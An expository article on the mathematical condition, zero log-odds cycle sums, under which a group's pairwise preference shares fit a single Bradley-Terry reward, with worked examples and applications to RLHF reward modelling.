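# When a group's pairwise preferences fit a single Bradley-Terry reward

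## Pairwise preferences, subgroups and the Bradley-Terry model

A pairwise comparison asks a person which of two options they prefer. People often find this easier than scoring a single item, so food scientists collect comparisons of roast pork, psychologists of handwriting, and AI developers of language model answers. The Bradley-Terry model is a standard formula for turning these comparisons into one score per option. The difference between two options' scores determines how often people choose one over the other. No set of scores can match the choices of some groups, and an exact condition identifies which groups these are.

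### Shares, profiles and pooled preferences

For a group of people and two options A and B, the preference share p(A,B) is the probability that a randomly drawn member prefers A to B. Without ties, p(B,A) = 1 − p(A,B), so three options give three numbers and n options give n(n − 1)/2. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) define the same quantity for the annotators who judge a language model's answers in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, and note that most of the methods they survey use only these shares as input.

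Suppose 60 patients and 40 nurses compare three answers to the same medical question. Answer A is brief, B is long, and C tells the reader to see a doctor.

| Comparison | Patients (60) | Nurses (40) | Everyone (100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 45 people, 0.75 | 20 people, 0.50 | 65 people, 0.65 |
| B over C | 45 people, 0.75 | 8 people, 0.20 | 53 people, 0.53 |
| A over C | 54 people, 0.90 | 8 people, 0.20 | 62 people, 0.62 |

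The patients' and nurses' columns, together with the group sizes 60 and 40, make up a preference profile, which records each subgroup's shares and size. The last column gives the pooled preferences, which are the averages of the subgroups' shares weighted by size. For A over B, the pooled share is 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.65. The pooled preferences don't determine the profile, because many other profiles also average to 0.65, 0.53 and 0.62, including one in which patients and nurses have the same shares.

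### One score for each option

In its older form the Bradley-Terry model gives every option a positive weight w and sets

p(A,B) = w(A) / (w(A) + w(B)).

Weights of 9, 3 and 1 for A, B and C produce the patients' column: 9/12 = 0.75 for A over B, 3/4 = 0.75 for B over C, and 9/10 = 0.9 for A over C. Weights of 1, 1 and 4 produce the nurses' column.

The newer form replaces each weight with its natural logarithm, r = log w. This number is the reward, and the formula becomes

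p(A,B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the reward difference. The patients' rewards are about 2.20, 1.10 and 0, and a difference of 1.10 gives a share of 0.75 anywhere on the scale. Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models, that only differences matter, so adding the same constant to every reward changes no share. This is equivalent to multiplying every weight in the older form by the same number.

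The odds of a share p are p/(1 − p), and its log-odds are log(p/(1 − p)), which is zero when p is one half and negative when p is smaller. Solving the Bradley-Terry formula for the reward difference shows that r(A) − r(B) equals the log-odds of p(A,B). The patients' shares of 0.75 have odds of 3 and log-odds of 1.10, and their share of 0.9 has odds of 9 and log-odds of 2.20.

The Bradley-Terry model restricts which tables of pairwise shares are possible. Bradley's review *Paired Comparisons* (1982) counts the free numbers in each. With t options, a table has t(t − 1)/2, while the model has t − 1, since one weight only sets the scale. For three options, the table has three free numbers and the model has two; for twenty-one options, the counts are 210 and 20.

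The formula has had several inventors. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone published a closely related model in which each option produces a fluctuating impression on the observer, who reports whichever impression is stronger. He assumed the fluctuations were normally distributed, so his link function (the increasing function that turns a reward difference into a probability) is the normal cumulative distribution function rather than the logistic function used in Bradley-Terry. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo then proposed the weights formula itself, for rating chess players, in a paper variously dated to 1928 or 1929. Glickman, in *Introductory note to 1928*, reports that the field was then mostly inactive for about 25 years and that its leading researchers in the 1950s did not cite Zermelo. *Was the Rasch model Almost the Zermelo model?* attributes this neglect partly to Zermelo's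 failure to stress that the ratio of two weights is the odds of winning. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered the formula in 1952 and advised readers to compare the logarithms of the weights. In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce derived it from an axiom about choice from sets of any size. Under this axiom, the probability of choosing an option is its weight divided by the total weight of the available options, which is the Bradley-Terry formula when there are two options.

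Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023) collect these derivations and many more in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, and note that the logistic and normal versions usually fit data almost equally well. In the patient example, given 0.75 for A over B and 0.75 for B over C, the logistic link implies 0.900 for A over C and the normal link implies 0.911, a difference too small for most surveys to detect. But a table that fits one link exactly will generally miss the other by a little, so any claim of an exact fit has to specify the link.

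### Two readings of a share

A share of 0.7 for A over B can describe one person who picks A seven times in ten, or ten people with fixed preferences, seven of whom prefer A. These cases are indistinguishable when there are only two options, but adding a third can reveal the difference.

Suppose p(A,B) and p(B,C) are both 0.7. If everyone has the same rewards and chooses randomly according to the Bradley-Terry model, p(A,C) must be 49/58, or about 0.84. Now suppose instead that each person has a fixed ranking. If 40% rank the options A-B-C, 30% A-C-B and 30% B-A-C, the first two shares are still 0.7, but p(A,C) is 1. If 40% rank them A-B-C, 30% C-A-B and 30% B-C-A, the first two shares are again 0.7, but p(A,C) is only 0.4. So when people differ in what they want, we can infer rather little about the third share from the other two.

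In *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, Thurstone derived his law for a single observer who judges the same pairs many times. He then extended it to a group whose members judge each pair once, and called the extension safe as long as the group is not "split in some curious way" by prejudices about particular features of the items. He soon tested it on a group he had deliberately left mixed. For *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences*, he asked 239 Chicago undergraduates which of two nationalities they would rather associate with, for all 210 pairs of 21 nationalities and races. One score for each nationality or race reproduced the share of students who preferred it in each pair with an average error of 0.03. For comparison, repeating a question shifted a share by 0.019 on average. Thurstone measured the error on the same shares he had used to compute the scores, which makes the fit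 look somewhat better than it is, though the effect is limited because the model has only 20 free parameters for 210 shares. The largest errors, averaging 0.06, were in comparisons that involved Jews. Jewish students made up 15% of the group, Thurstone described prejudice against them as common among the others, and he suspected that opinion about Jews had two peaks.

Pooling can also hide a disagreement completely. Bradley retells an example from the 1952 paper in which two judges tasted pork from hogs on three diets and compared each pair of diets five times. The first judge chose diet 1 once and each of the other diets seven times. The second chose diet 1 seven times, diet 2 five times and diet 3 three times. The pooled totals of 8, 12 and 10 hide the fact that the first judge's least preferred diet was the second's favorite, and a test on them gives no evidence that diet matters (a chi-square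 of 1.07 on two degrees of freedom). The test for disagreement between the judges gives about 8.5 by Bradley's formula, also on two degrees of freedom, which chance alone would exceed in roughly one experiment in seventy. That probability relies on a large-sample approximation, and there were only thirty comparisons.

Newer work on language models tends to combine the two readings. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) assumes many types of person, each with its own reward and each choosing randomly according to the Bradley-Terry formula. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) assumes that each annotator has their own values and answers only once. The share of the whole group that prefers one answer is then an average of logistic functions of different reward differences, and such averages do not in general follow the formula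 for any single reward. We also cannot tell from the pooled data which situation produced them. Halpern and colleagues cite results showing that with one comparison per annotator, a population that is indifferent between two answers looks the same as one that splits evenly into strong supporters of each.

### Condorcet's paradox

In the example above with p(A,C) = 0.4, most people prefer A to B, most prefer B to C, and most prefer C to A. This pattern is called a Condorcet cycle. The simplest case has three groups of equal size, each with its own fixed ranking.

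| Group (one third each) | Prefers A to B? | Prefers B to C? | Prefers C to A? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks A-B-C | yes | yes | no |
| Ranks B-C-A | no | yes | yes |
| Ranks C-A-B | yes | no | yes |
| Share of everyone | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

A loop like this, in which a majority prefers each option to the next and the last to the first, is a Condorcet cycle. Every member's ranking is consistent, and the loop appears only in the averages. There is also no Condorcet winner, an option that a majority prefers to each of the others in one-to-one comparisons. No reward can reproduce the bottom row of the table, because a share above one half requires a higher reward for the preferred option. A would need a higher reward than B, B a higher one than C, and C a higher one than A.

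### How language models are trained on comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses comparisons to train a language model to give answers people prefer. The model writes two answers to the same prompt, and an annotator picks one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that these choices are judgments shaped by instructions, time pressure and cultural context. It also warns that two reasonable annotators may disagree, and that a longer or more confident answer can win without being better.

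Developers then fit a reward model. This is usually a language model with a small extra layer that reads the prompt and an answer and outputs one number, the reward. As Lambert derives it, the training objective is the Bradley-Terry formula again. Take the probability that the formula assigns to the annotator's actual pick, take its logarithm and flip the sign, and the loss for one comparison is

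log(1 + exp(−(r(chosen) − r(rejected)))).

The loss is 0.13 if the reward model scores the chosen answer 2 points above the rejected one, 0.69 if it scores them equally, and 2.13 if it scores the chosen answer 2 points lower. Training adjusts the reward model to lower the average loss over the whole dataset.

If there is only one pair of answers, a share p of annotators prefer A to B, and d = r(A) − r(B), then the average loss is p·log(1 + exp(−d)) + (1 − p)·log(1 + exp(d)). Its slope in d is σ(d) − p, where σ is the logistic function, so the loss is lowest when the model's predicted share σ(d) equals p. This happens when d equals the log-odds of p, which is about 0.85 for p = 0.7. With several answers, each reward affects several gaps, and there may be no set of rewards whose gaps match the log-odds for every pair. Training still returns a compromise in that case, even when the preferences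 form a Condorcet cycle.

In the last stage, developers train the language model, now called the policy, to write answers that score well. Training on reward alone could move the policy far from its starting point, toward whatever answers the reward model scores highly, so the objective subtracts a penalty for moving away from a reference model, typically the version from before this stage. In Halpern and colleagues' formulation, the policy maximises its expected reward minus 1/β times its Kullback-Leibler divergence from the reference model, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. The optimal policy's probability for each answer is the reference model's probability times exp(β·r), where r is the answer's reward, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one.

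This last step depends on the size of the reward gaps as well as their order. If the reference model writes two answers equally often and their reward gap is log 3, as for a pair with a share of 0.75, the policy favours the better answer by 3 to 1 at β = 1 and by 81 to 1 at β = 4. An error in the gap grows in the same way. This is one reason it matters whether a reward matches the shares exactly or only ranks the answers correctly.

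*Deep Reinforcement Learning* still lists the Bradley-Terry objective as the most common one for reward models, although annotators disagree. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) examines when a Bradley-Terry model can represent a set of preferences. A table of shares is embeddable if a single reward reproduces every share exactly through the Bradley-Terry formula. The patients' table is embeddable, with weights 9, 3 and 1, and so is the nurses', with weights 1, 1 and 4. The Condorcet table is not. Pooling people with different preferences can also destroy embeddability. The pooled column of 0.65, 0.53 and 0.62 contains no cycle and ranks A above B and B above C, as a reward would, but whether any reward reproduces it exactly depends on how its log-odds add up around the loop from A to B to C and back to A.

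## The condition for a single reward to exist

In the pooled column of the patients-and-nurses example, the log-odds are 0.62 for A over B and 0.12 for B over C. If a single reward produced both, the log-odds for A over C would be their sum, 0.74, and about 68 of the 100 people would prefer A to C. Only 62 do, so no single reward fits the column.

We can also see this by adding the log-odds around the loop. They are 0.62 from A to B, 0.12 from B to C and −0.49 from C back to A, so the total, called the loop's cycle sum, is 0.25. If a single reward fit these preferences, the cycle sum would be zero, because the reward differences around a closed loop cancel. Conversely, if every cycle sum is zero, such a reward exists.

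### The theorem and its proof

Write ℓ(A,B) for the log-odds of p(A,B). Since p(B,A) = 1 − p(A,B), swapping the options flips the sign, so ℓ(B,A) = −ℓ(A,B). For shares strictly between 0 and 1, the theorem is:

*A table of shares is embeddable if and only if the log-odds add up to zero around every closed loop of comparisons.*

Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, proves it in a form that allows for missing pairs, and the argument needs only addition.

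Suppose first that some reward r reproduces the table. Each log-odds is then a difference of rewards, and around the loop A, B, C they add up to

(r(A) − r(B)) + (r(B) − r(C)) + (r(C) − r(A)) = 0.

Every reward appears once with a plus and once with a minus. This works for a loop of any length.

Now suppose instead that every cycle sum is zero. We have to build a reward. Pick any option, call it O, and set r(O) = 0. For any other option X, find a chain of comparisons that leads from X to O, and let r(X) be the sum of the log-odds along it. (If the comparisons fall into unconnected clusters, do this once in each cluster.)

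There may be several chains from X to O, so we must show that they all give the same sum. If we go from X to O along one chain and return along another, the log-odds on the round trip add up to the first chain's sum minus the second's. Wherever the trip revisits an option, we can split it into two shorter round trips, and we can keep splitting until no piece revisits an option before returning to its start. Each piece is then either a proper loop, whose sum is zero by assumption, or a single comparison walked forward and back, which cancels because ℓ(B,A) = −ℓ(A,B). The whole trip therefore adds up to zero, so the two chains have the same sum.

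The reward r reproduces the shares. For any compared pair X and Y, one chain from X to O steps to Y and then follows Y's chain, so r(X) = ℓ(X,Y) + r(Y). The gap r(X) − r(Y) is therefore the log-odds of p(X,Y), and the Bradley-Terry formula gives the share p(X,Y).

The reward is also unique, up to an added constant, if the comparisons connect all the options. Two rewards that both fit have the same gap on every compared pair, so they differ by the same constant on all connected options. When the options fall into unconnected clusters, each cluster has its own free constant. Language model data usually has such clusters, because annotators compare answers to the same prompt. Their choices don't determine whether an answer to one prompt should get a higher reward than an answer to another.

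Here are the cycle sums for the tables introduced so far.

| Table | ℓ(A,B) | ℓ(B,C) | ℓ(C,A) | Cycle sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients (weights 9, 3, 1) | log 3 | log 3 | −log 9 | 0 |
| Nurses (weights 1, 1, 4) | 0 | −log 4 | log 4 | 0 |
| Patients and nurses pooled | 0.62 | 0.12 | −0.49 | 0.25 |
| Condorcet's three groups | log 2 | log 2 | log 2 | 3 log 2, about 2.08 |

For the patients, set r(C) = 0. Then r(B) is 1.10, and r(A) is 2.20 whether we compare A with C directly or go through B. In the Condorcet table, the two routes disagree, giving A a reward of −0.69 directly and 1.39 through B. Dong (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, attributes the lack of a single reward that ranks all the answers consistently to such cycles among pooled annotators. The pooled preferences of the patients and nurses also don't fit a single reward, even though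 they contain no Condorcet cycle.

A nonzero cycle sum doesn't identify which share is faulty. Georgakopoulos and Tyros (2016) observe in *The Bradley-Terry condition is L_1-testable* that we can repair a three-option loop by changing any one of its shares. In the pooled column, we could raise A over C from 0.62 to 0.68, lower A over B from 0.65 to 0.59, or lower B over C from 0.53 to 0.47. The last change would turn a majority for B into a majority for C.

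A zero cycle sum also doesn't mean that the reward measures quality. Suppose the patients favor short answers, which adds 1 to A's log-odds in every comparison. Their log-odds become 2.10 for A over B, 1.10 for B over C and 3.20 for A over C. The cycle sum is still zero, so a single reward still fits, but it now includes the bias. Xing shows that the sum stays at zero under any bias that gives each option a fixed bonus, and under uniform inattention, which shrinks every gap by the same factor. Uneven attention can change the sum, so a group can fail the test even when all its members want the same thing. For example, if the patients have no bias but skim only when they compare A with C, and this halves that gap from 2.20 to 1.10, the cycle sum becomes 1.10.

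### How many equations a table has to satisfy

Ten options contain 556,014 different loops. Fortunately, when the group has compared every pair, we only need to check loops of three.

If every triangle has a cycle sum of zero, so does every longer loop. For example, take the loop A, B, C, D and add a detour from C to A and back. This splits the loop into the triangles A, B, C and A, C, D without changing its sum, because ℓ(C,A) and ℓ(A,C) cancel. If both triangles have a cycle sum of zero, so does the loop. We can cut longer loops into triangles in the same way. Georgakopoulos and Tyros prove that it is enough to check the triangles through any one option. With ten options there are 36 of these, one for each pair among the other nine.

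We get the same number for m options by subtracting the reward's m − 1 free values from the table's m(m − 1)/2 shares, which leaves

m(m − 1)/2 − (m − 1) = (m − 1)(m − 2)/2

equations. Three options leave one, ten leave 45 − 9 = 36, and Thurstone's 21 nationalities leave 190. None of these equations is redundant, because each triangle through A includes one share that no other triangle through A includes. We could break any one equation and keep all the rest.

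We can freely choose the nine shares that involve A, and these determine the other 36. If we picked all 45 at random from a continuous range, the probability of an embeddable table would be zero. An exactly embeddable table therefore needs an explanation, such as everyone having the same reward and choosing by the Bradley-Terry formula. There is no obvious reason for a mixed group's shares to satisfy all 36 equations.

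Approximate embeddability is less fragile. Georgakopoulos and Tyros show that if every triangle through one option has a cycle sum between −0.05 and 0.05, the reward we read off from that option reproduces every share to within about 5% of its value. They also give a quick check for tables that are far from embeddable. If we would have to shift the shares by at least 0.1 on average to make a table embeddable, then at least a tenth of its triangles have nonzero cycle sums. Eleven triangles picked at random will then include at least one of these with a probability of at least two thirds, however many options there are. The check only works with exact shares. When we estimate shares from votes, sampling error makes almost every cycle sum nonzero, so we need a statistical test instead.

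### The same condition in other fields

Statisticians, psychologists and probability theorists each arrived at this condition by their own route. Hamilton and colleagues trace one version to the statistician I. J. Good, who proposed in 1955 that odds should multiply along a chain:

odds of A over C = (odds of A over B) × (odds of B over C).

For the patients, this gives 9 = 3 × 3. Taking logarithms gives ℓ(A,C) = ℓ(A,B) + ℓ(B,C), and moving everything to one side gives a cycle sum of zero. Hamilton and colleagues also mention the name "arbitrage free", because if the odds were exchange rates, nobody could profit by trading around a loop. In the Condorcet table each rate is 2, so one trip around the loop would multiply a trader's money by eight.

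Hamilton and colleagues motivate Good's rule with indirect comparisons, an argument they take from a 1983 paper by Jech. Suppose we can't compare A with C directly, so we ask one person about A and B and another about B and C. We declare A the winner over C if A beats B and B beats C, declare C the winner if both results are reversed, and otherwise declare no winner. When there is a winner, the odds that it is A are p(A,B)p(B,C) to p(B,A)p(C,B), the product of the two separate odds. In an embeddable table, these indirect odds equal the direct odds of A over C. In the pooled column, the indirect odds are 2.09 and the direct odds are 1.63. Jech considered this method the only correct way to compare teams in an incomplete tournament, a claim that Hamilton and colleagues find "a little bold".

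Psychologists know the condition as the product rule, the name that Luce and Suppes used in 1965:

p(A,B) p(B,C) p(C,A) = p(A,C) p(C,B) p(B,A).

If three randomly chosen people are each asked one question, about A and B, B and C, and C and A respectively, the left side is the probability that their answers form the loop A over B, B over C, C over A. The right side is the probability of the reverse loop. For the patients, both are 0.056. For everyone pooled, they are 0.131 and 0.102, and the logarithm of their ratio is the cycle sum of 0.25. For Condorcet's groups, they are 8/27 and 1/27. Some loops are therefore normal even in an embeddable table, because the rule only requires the two directions to be equally likely.

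*Multialternative Neural Decision Processes* (2020) credits the product rule to a 1957 work by Luce and identifies it with Kolmogorov's criterion from the theory of Markov chains. A Markov chain is a process that jumps between states at random, with probabilities that depend only on its current state. We can build one from a table of shares by moving a marker between the options. At each step, we pick another option at random, ask a random member of the group to choose between it and the marked option, and move the marker to the one they prefer.

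A chain is reversible if, in the long run, jumps between any two options are equally frequent in both directions. With weights of 9, 3 and 1, the marker spends 9/13 of its time on A, 3/13 on B and 1/13 on C. Jumps from A to B make up 9/13 × 1/2 × 1/4 = 9/104 of all steps, and jumps from B to A make up 3/13 × 1/2 × 3/4 = 9/104. In the Condorcet example, the marker spends a third of its time on each option, but it jumps from B to A twice as often as from A to B. It tends to circulate from B to A to C and back to B, so its path would look different in reverse.

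Kolmogorov's criterion, from 1936, is that a chain is reversible when the jump probabilities around every loop have the same product in both directions. The chance of picking each option appears equally often on both sides, so it cancels and leaves the product rule. If the chain is reversible and the marker spends a fraction π(A) of its time on A and π(B) on B, then π(A)p(B,A) = π(B)p(A,B). The odds of A over B are therefore π(A)/π(B), so the fractions serve as Bradley-Terry weights. *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (2024) proves that this equivalence holds even when people have compared only some of the pairs, provided the comparisons connect all the options.

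### When winners and losers are independent

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* gives a newer condition, based on how the data came about. Its main representability theorem states that a dataset's shares are embeddable if, for each prompt, the chosen and rejected answers are statistically independent.

To see why, let p₊(A) be the probability that the chosen answer is A, and p₋(A) the probability that the rejected answer is A. Under independence, records with A chosen and B rejected have probability p₊(A)p₋(B), and records with the roles swapped have probability p₊(B)p₋(A). The odds of A over B are therefore

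[p₊(A)/p₋(A)] / [p₊(B)/p₋(B)].

This is a ratio of two weights, so the table is embeddable, and the reward of an answer is log(p₊/p₋). The reward is positive if the answer appears more often among the winners than among the losers. For example, if the winner is A, B or C with probabilities 9/13, 3/13 and 1/13, the loser is each with probability 1/3, and records where both are the same are ignored, the resulting dataset has the patients' shares.

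Developers can make the shares satisfy the condition by having a strong model write the winners and a weak model write the losers, without letting either see the other's answers. The condition then holds no matter what people think of the answers.

Conversely, if a table is embeddable, then some dataset with the same shares has independent winners and losers, but the real dataset may not. For example, suppose the patients judged each of the three pairs equally often. Their shares are embeddable, but the winner and the loser are dependent because nobody compares an answer with itself. Finding dependence in a dataset therefore doesn't prove that no reward can fit it.

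*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* gives edited answers, where someone produces the chosen answer by improving the rejected one, as a likely problem case. Dependence is very strong there, but the reason no reward fits can be simpler. If each rejected answer is compared only with its own corrected version, the comparisons contain no loops, so no cycle sum can violate the condition. The reward fails because the corrected version wins every time.

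### Unanimous pairs

The theorem requires shares strictly between 0 and 1 because the logistic function never reaches either value. If everyone prefers A to B, the odds are infinite, and no finite reward gap reproduces the share.

Training on a single unanimous pair never converges, because widening the gap between the two rewards always lowers the loss, from 0.007 at a gap of 5 to 0.00005 at a gap of 10. In practice, the gap depends on when training stops and on any penalty for large rewards. Butler and Whelan, in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, describe the same problem in ordinary statistical fitting, where the best estimate of a probability can be 0 or 1. They credit Ford with finding, in 1957, the exact condition for avoiding it. However we divide the options into two groups, each group must contain an option that someone preferred to one in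 the other group.

Ford's condition is much easier to satisfy than embeddability. In the earlier group, 40% rank the options A-B-C, 30% A-C-B and 30% B-A-C. Everyone prefers A to C, so no finite reward fits exactly. But some people prefer B to A and some prefer C to B, which is enough to keep the best-fitting rewards finite. With equal numbers of votes on each pair, the best fit gives a probability of about 0.92 that A is preferred to C. If everyone preferred A to both B and C, the gap between A's reward and the other two would grow without limit.

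Observed unanimity often results from a small sample. If only one person judges a pair, the observed share is 0 or 1 whatever the group thinks, so the condition has to apply to the group's underlying shares. A common workaround, which Xing uses on real votes, is to add half a vote to each side before computing log-odds so that they stay finite. A result of 10 to 0 then has log-odds of 3.04 and 100 to 0 has 5.30, so the values reflect how many people voted as much as how strongly the group feels.

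### Pairs that nobody compared

Annotators rarely compare every pair. Missing pairs make the condition easier to satisfy, because the log-odds have to sum to zero only around loops in which every pair was compared. If the comparisons connect all m items, the number of independent equations is the number of compared pairs minus (m − 1).

Xing uses votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare the answers of two language models. Once ties and pairs with fewer than 100 decisive votes are removed, the largest connected set has 32 models and 74 compared pairs. That leaves 74 − 31 = 43 equations. If people had compared all 496 pairs, there would be 465 equations.

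When some pairs are missing, checking triangles may not be enough. Suppose people compare four options only in a loop, A with B, B with C, C with D and D with A. The loop contains no triangle, but its four log-odds still have to add up to zero. In general, we can pick m − 1 comparisons that connect all the options without forming a loop and compute a reward from them. Each remaining comparison closes one loop, and it agrees with the reward if that loop's cycle sum is zero.

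When the comparisons contain no loops, every table with shares strictly between 0 and 1 is embeddable, so a perfect fit is no evidence that the rewards predict the missing pairs correctly. If nobody asks Condorcet's three groups to compare A and C, the two remaining shares are 2/3 for A over B and 2/3 for B over C. Rewards of 1.39 for A, 0.69 for B and 0 for C reproduce both shares exactly, but they predict that 80% of people prefer A to C, when only a third do.

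### Nearly unanimous pairs

In an embeddable table, two shares of a triple determine the third. If p is the share for A over B and q the share for B over C, the share for A over C is

pq / (pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)).

Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, study how much this implied share moves when p moves a little. Its slope with respect to p is

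q(1 − q) / (p + q − 2pq − 1)².

When both of the patients' shares are 0.75, the slope is 0.48, so raising p by one percentage point raises the implied share by about half a point. At p = 0.99 and q = 0.02, the slope is 22. Here almost everyone prefers both A and C to B, so the implied preference between A and C depends on which of the two majorities is larger.

| A over B | B over C | Implied A over C |
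|---|---|---|
| 0.9801 | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.67 |
| 0.9999 | 0.02 | 0.995 |

The paper prints 0.96 for the last case, but its formula gives 0.995. The first column changes by less than two percentage points, while the implied preference goes from an even split to near-unanimity. Two strong preferences that point the same way don't cause this sensitivity. With p and q both at 0.99, the slope is only 0.01.

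Equal steps in a share can be very unequal steps in odds. Raising a share from 0.5 to 0.599 takes the odds from 1 to about 1.5, while raising it by the same amount from 0.9 takes them from 9 to 999. *Modelling intransitivity in pairwise comparisons with application to baseball data* (2021) gives this as the reason for measuring departures from the Bradley-Terry model in log-odds.

Xu and Kankanhalli also looked for this sensitivity in a trained language model. They wrote artificial datasets of questions about whether the speaker prefers dogs, cats or birds. In each dataset, one animal beat a second in 99% of their comparisons, and the first was never compared with the third. The share of comparisons in which the second beat the third varied across datasets from 0% to 100%. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on each dataset with direct preference optimization, which fits the language model to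 comparisons without training a separate reward model, and then asked for its preferences 200 times per question. Learned preferences swung from near 0 to near 1 after fairly small changes in the training shares. But some of the jumps happened where the formula predicts no great sensitivity, which they suspect is due to biases in the model and difficulties in optimization. The experiment shows that such swings occur, but it is weaker evidence that the formula explains them.

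They see a trade-off for developers, who can either represent strong preferences accurately and accept unstable predictions on unseen pairs, or soften those preferences to make the predictions more stable. Softening is also a problem when the strong preference is something like not helping with violence.

Strong preferences also make the cycle-sum condition harder to check. With 100 votes on a pair, the standard error of its log-odds is about 0.2 if the group is evenly split and about 1.0 if 99% prefer the same option. In a loop with one nearly unanimous pair, sampling error alone could easily produce a cycle sum several times the 0.25 found for the pooled patients and nurses.

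## How the condition differs from transitivity and other weaker conditions

Condorcet cycles, a common explanation for the Bradley-Terry model's failures, rule out a single reward, but many tables without a cycle don't fit one either. If we pick three shares uniformly at random, they form a cycle with probability 1/4 and are embeddable with probability zero. Most tables fail for reasons milder than a cycle, and the reason matters because changing the formula fixes only some failures. The examples below list the three shares in the order p(A,B), p(B,C), p(A,C).

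### A different link function

Suppose the shares preferring A to B, B to C and A to C are 0.841, 0.841 and 0.977. Rewards of 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C reproduce these shares exactly under Thurstone's normal link, which gives 0.841 at a reward difference of 1 and 0.977 at a difference of 2. No Bradley-Terry reward fits them, because that model requires the odds of A over C to equal the odds of A over B multiplied by the odds of B over C. Those two odds are both about 5.3, so the odds of A over C should be about 28, but they are about 43.

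The cycle-sum theorem holds for any increasing link if we replace the log-odds with the reward difference that would produce each share under that link. For the normal link, that difference is the z-score, the number of standard deviations above the mean. The z-scores here add up to 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, while the log-odds add up to −0.42. With three options, a table can fit both links only if at least two options tie, because log-odds grow faster than z-scores as a share approaches 1.

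Here too the difference is small. The logistic link implies a probability of 0.966 that A is preferred to C, and we would need about 1,300 votes on each pair for the cycle sum to be two standard errors from zero. The error is more noticeable if we care about the minority, since the link implies that 3.4% of people prefer C to A when only 2.3% do.

There is also no strong reason to expect the logistic link in particular. Hamilton and colleagues introduce Good's rule that odds multiply along a chain with the simpler intuition that if B beats C more often than it beats D, then A should also beat C more often than it beats D. They call Good's rule perhaps the simplest way to guarantee this. But every increasing link guarantees it, so the intuition supports a single reward without favoring a particular link.

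### Majorities that no link can produce

Shares of 0.7 for A over B, 0.7 for B over C and 0.6 for A over C are a more serious failure. The majority preferences have no cycle, but a single reward that fits the first two shares must rank A above B and B above C. The reward gap between A and C is then larger than the gap between A and B, so any increasing link gives A over C a share above 0.7. Switching to another increasing link therefore cannot make a single reward fit these shares.

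Three conditions, all called stochastic transitivity, describe how far a table is from this problem. Each applies when at least half the group prefers A to B and at least half prefers B to C.

- *Strong stochastic transitivity* requires p(A,C) to be at least as large as the larger of the other two shares.
- *Moderate stochastic transitivity* requires it to be at least as large as the smaller one.
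- *Weak stochastic transitivity* only requires it to be at least one half.

Rastogi, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2020) arrange these conditions in a hierarchy in *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions*. Every table from the Bradley-Terry or Thurstone model comes from a single reward with some link function, and every table that comes from a single reward in this way is strongly transitive. Strong transitivity implies moderate transitivity, which implies weak transitivity. None of the converses holds in general.

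The shares 0.7, 0.7 and 0.6 are only weakly transitive. The pooled shares for patients and nurses, 0.65, 0.53 and 0.62, are moderately transitive because 0.62 is above 0.53, but not strongly transitive because 0.62 is below 0.65. This means no other link would fit the pooled shares either, so their nonzero cycle sum isn't due to the choice of the logistic function.

Three shares picked at random are weakly transitive with probability 3/4. When they are, the preference between the top and bottom options is equally likely to be the strongest, the middle or the weakest of the three. The shares are therefore moderately transitive with probability 1/2 and strongly transitive with probability 1/4.

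With three options and no ties, a table in which p(A,C) is strictly the largest share always fits some link, because we can choose the rewards and draw an increasing curve through the three points. With four options, there may be no such link. *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) gives an example with four cars whose fuel economies are 20, 18, 12 and 6 kilometers per liter. Car 1 is the most comfortable and car 4 the least. Buyers always choose the more economical car if the difference is at least 10 kilometers per liter. Otherwise they choose by comfort, with some randomness.

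Car 1 beats car 2 in 6/8 of choices, car 3 beats car 4 in 5/8, and car 1 beats car 3 in 7/8. Car 2 always beats car 4, because it goes 12 kilometers further on a liter. If a single reward r produced these shares, then 6/8 being larger than 5/8 would mean that

r(1) − r(2) > r(3) − r(4).

Adding r(2) − r(3) to both sides gives

r(1) − r(3) > r(2) − r(4),

so car 1 would have to beat car 3 at least as often as car 2 beats car 4. It doesn't, because 7/8 is less than 1. The buyers are strongly transitive and agree on the order of the cars, but they use two criteria, and one number per car can't represent both. Shah and colleagues also prove that this is more than a small misfit. For any number of options from four upward, there are strongly transitive tables whose average squared distance from everything a single reward can produce, under any link, stays above a fixed constant.

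### Disagreement or difficulty

A group can violate strong transitivity because its members want different things. For example, the shares 0.7, 0.7 and 0.6 appear if 60% of people rank the options A-B-C, 20% C-B-A, 10% B-C-A and 10% C-A-B. They can also appear if everyone agrees that A is best and C is worst but finds those two hard to compare. Si (2026), in *Is Complexity the Problem?*, gives the example of a professor choosing a laptop. She can easily compare two laptops that differ only in color. If they differ in operating system, speed and storage, the comparison is harder and her choices are more random, even if one laptop is clearly better for her.

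We can model this by dividing each reward gap by a number for that pair's difficulty. With the logistic link and a difficulty of 1 for the other two pairs, the comparison of A with C needs a difficulty of about 4.2 to bring its share down to 0.6. According to Si, the model covers the weakly transitive tables if difficulty can be any positive number, and the moderately transitive ones if difficulty has to behave like a distance, so that the difficulty for A and C is at most the sum of the difficulties for the other two pairs. Here 4.2 is more than 1 + 1, which matches the failure of moderate transitivity.

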